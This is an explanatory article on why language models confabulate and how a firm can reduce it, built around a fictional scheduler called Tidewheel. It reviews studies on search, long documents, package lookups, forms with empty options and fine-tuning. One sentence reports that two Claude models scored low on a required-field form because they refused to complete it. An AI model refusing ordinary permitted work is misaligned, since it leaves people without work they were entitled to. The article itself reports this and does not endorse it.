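Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average confabulation rate, but slightly raised its rate for programming and GPT-5.2's rate for legal cases. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates themselves are out of date.

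Search reduced the models' reference errors more than it reduced their unsupported claims. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A company search tool that returns only titles and short extracts could cause the same problem.

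Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again in later replies in the same conversation. After a wrong answer about Tidewheel, an employee may do better to start a new conversation than to correct the model in the old one.

In a separate test with short questions about artworks and research papers, models guessed more often about obscure real items than about invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a few traces of an item in the training data are enough to encourage a guess. A few passages about Tidewheel in the prompt might have a similar effect, but the test didn't cover this.

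Long documents also cause trouble. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on questions that the supplied documents didn't answer. Some questions were about names that weren't in the documents. Others were about an optional detail that a particular document left out, much as a manual might describe Tidewheel's retries without giving a maximum.

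With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models to 5–7%. The fabrication rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it exceeded 10% for all 11 models that could take that much text. Pasting in a whole manual is therefore riskier than pasting in the relevant pages.

A model can be good at finding facts and still invent answers when the facts are missing. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 235B had similar overall accuracy, at about 92% and 90%. But GLM invented answers to about 3–6% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen did so for about 20–23%. A firm that tests a model only on questions that its documents can answer would miss this difference.

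Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes how to build a suitable test that doesn't require marking answers by hand. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as the parties, dates and rent for each lease. It then inserts these facts into document templates, keeping them consistent across documents. The database is the answer key and also records what each document leaves out. The freight firm could use this method to write manuals for 50 made-up schedulers, leaving the maximum number of attempts out of ten of the manuals.

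### When the search finds a near match

A typical retrieval program splits documents into short passages and returns those most similar to the question, even if they don't contain the answer. Suppose the freight firm once used a scheduler called Millrace, whose old manual has a long section on retrying failed jobs. Tidewheel's settings file has only a few short lines on the subject. A search for "How does Tidewheel retry failed jobs?" might rank the Millrace section first, and the model might then present Millrace's rules as Tidewheel's.

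A page about the right tool can also answer only part of the question. It might list Tidewheel's 11-minute wait between attempts but no maximum number of attempts, and the model might add "up to three times". The citation would support the delay but not the limit. The DoGBench agents made this kind of error when they found related material and assumed the rest.

Both errors are easier to catch if the model has to quote the line that supports each detail. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the file, and a person can check whether it is about Tidewheel and supports the whole claim.

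### Checking names against a registry or code index

A program can look up every package name in a registry before anyone installs it. Dasu and colleagues found that 47% of the hallucinations in their experiment involved installing, importing or calling something that doesn't exist, so a lookup could flag them. Another 43% could run without any such error and were wrong only in the comments or explanation.

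A package name suggested by a model may also exist but belong to the wrong package. One model recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files, but the Python package of that name is for an unrelated machine-learning method. Attackers can also register names that models tend to invent, a practice known as slopsquatting, so a package found by looking up the name may be dangerous to install.

A public registry doesn't list a firm's private packages, so checking package names against it alone would reject real ones. The firm can instead build its own index from its code and documentation.

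*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks generated Android code without running it. The program splits the code into its parts, works out what type of object each command acts on, and looks up the command in an index built from the official Android documentation. This catches invented names, as well as real commands used on an object that doesn't have them.

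They tested it on 51 tasks in which two open-weight models had to replace outdated Android commands.

| Checker | Share of alarms that were right | Share of hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Index, code from Qwen2.5 | 100% | 73% |
| Index, code from Codestral | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge, code from Qwen2.5 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge, code from Codestral | 50% | 56% |

The test was small, but it supports looking names up in the index rather than asking another model. The index can't catch every error, though. Of the 68 failed replies, 21 contained no invented names but used real ones incorrectly.

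An index of Tidewheel's settings would have the same limit. It would flag a line that turns on a dead-letter queue if Tidewheel has no such setting, but it would pass "max_attempts = 3" if the setting exists, even if the firm's value is seven. To catch that error, the program also has to compare the value with the settings file.

### Allowing an empty field

Usman proposes fixing forms by adding a choice such as "insufficient evidence" to each fixed list and letting other fields stay empty. This takes about one line per field. The table shows how often models invented a reaction to the social media posts.

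| Model | Free text | Form with an empty option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The change solved the problem for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 also used the option in most trials. The other models often ignored it. The figures for Opus and Haiku in the last column are low mostly because these models refused to complete the form.

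A further test by Usman counts against the idea that the effort of following a form makes models miss the option to leave a field empty. Usman used software that forced five open-weight models to follow the form exactly but still let them choose "insufficient evidence". In about 200 replies, the models never left the sentiment, themes or sample reaction empty. They were able to use the option, because they chose it 12 times for how controversial the post was.

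Written instructions were not a reliable substitute. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment but gave them the form with required fields. The instruction made no difference for four of them, including GPT-5.5, though Usman ran only ten trials per model.

A firm should test whether its chosen model leaves a field empty when the documents don't contain the answer, and whether it also does so when they do. This test is still needed if the schema requires a source, because a model can make up a source too.

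### Training a model on company documents

A firm might prefer to fine-tune a model on its manuals so employees don't have to supply them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a risk in this approach. They sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S model ever answered them correctly in repeated attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

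The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to the test questions. This equation describes the relationship:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. The equation predicts about 44% accuracy for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts, and about 29% if the facts were all unknown.

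Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. That would suit a firm that only wants to teach a style of answering, but would be little use to one that wants the model to learn Tidewheel's manual. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that found the same effect in longer answers.

Company documents may be an especially difficult case. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught a small model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about all four kinds of fact. When every question about one kind of fact concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for people it already knew. Even a few new facts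 seriously reduced accuracy if the training set had no familiar facts of the same kind. Manuals for in-house tools would probably resemble this case, since every fact of a given kind, such as a retry limit, is new to the model.

The training also weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question. An answer that depends less on the name must depend more on the rest of the question, as a schema-driven guess does. Adding familiar facts at the end of training restored this attention. When these facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts.

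Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested another remedy, self-distillation. They trained a model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on new facts as well, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on facts it already knew by about 15 percentage points. Self-distillation reduced that drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

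Experiments suggest that similar names interfere with one another. After learning facts about invented places with city-like names, a language model made more mistakes about real cities. Facts about places with random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them.

All these studies measure damage to facts the model already knew. They don't show whether a model trained on Tidewheel's manual would guess more often about details the manual omits, which matters more to the freight firm. Fu and colleagues found that training a model on new facts can make it worse at judging what it knows, which is a reason for concern. For now, it is safer to fine-tune for the style and vocabulary of answers and keep the facts in documents, which are also easier to correct when a setting changes.

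### Models trained to rely on supplied evidence

Another approach is to build a model with fewer facts of its own to fall back on. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most names in their pre-training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". They trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the text had placeholders or real names. When someone uses the anonymised model, a program makes the same replacements in the question and documents, then restores the names in the answer.

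The anonymised models could recall almost no facts without documents, but they did better than the ordinary models when given passages from a Wikipedia search. On one set of real search-engine questions, an anonymised model with 1.7 billion weights scored 44.9% and abstained on 19% of questions, while its ordinary counterpart scored 35.7% and abstained on 11%.

The anonymised model also did better when the search failed. When the right passage was missing from the results, it scored 62.7 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the ordinary model scored 54.3. With the right passage, the scores were 89.4 and 86.1. The new training therefore offset only a small part of the harm from a missing passage. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers fine-tuned them separately for each test, so the results may not carry over to a large assistant.

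The method also leaves schemas largely intact. It hides which person or company a sentence is about, but the researchers deliberately kept numbers, so the training text still contains many sentences in which some scheduler makes three attempts. A model trained this way could learn nothing about any particular scheduler but still strongly associate schedulers with three attempts. If the supplied page on Tidewheel gave no maximum number of attempts, the model might still answer three.

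### The scheduler question, worked through

The freight firm can combine these remedies to answer the question "How does Tidewheel retry failed jobs?" No published study has tested the whole procedure, but most of its steps address failures that researchers have observed.

1. **Find the source that decides the answer.** For Tidewheel, this is the settings file for the version now running, together with the code that reads it. The manual may be out of date.
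2. **Check the passages before the model uses them.** Each should concern Tidewheel, the current version and the right kind of job. Any pages about Millrace should go.
3. **Ask whether the files contain the answer.** The employee asks, "Do these files state how Tidewheel retries failed jobs?" before asking for an explanation or any code.
4. **Use a short form.** The model fills in each detail with a value and the line that supports it. Every field allows "not stated".
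5. **Check the form automatically.** A program confirms that each quoted line appears in the file, that each setting is in the index and that the values match.
6. **Look for exceptions.** The employee searches for every other place that changes the same settings.
7. **Ask a person about the remaining gaps.** The maintainers may know the answer, or they can run a job that is designed to fail on a test system.

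The invented results below show what each step adds.

| Detail | Model's entry in the form | Supporting line | Result of the later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between attempts | 11 minutes | "retry_delay = 11m" | Confirmed |
| Whether the delay grows | Not stated | None | The maintainers say that it stays the same |
| Maximum attempts | Seven | "max_attempts = 7" | True by default, but another file sets one attempt for payment jobs |
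| After the last attempt | Not stated | None | Still unknown |

The answer would have been wrong for payments without the search for exceptions, even though the quoted line was real. If the form had required a choice between "fixed delay" and "exponential backoff", the model might well have chosen exponential backoff.

The employee can now have the model write a reply from the checked table:

> By default, Tidewheel waits a fixed 11 minutes after each failure and makes up to seven attempts. Payment jobs get only one attempt. I don't know what happens to a job after its last attempt. Many schedulers move it to a dead-letter queue, so you could ask the maintainers whether Tidewheel has one.
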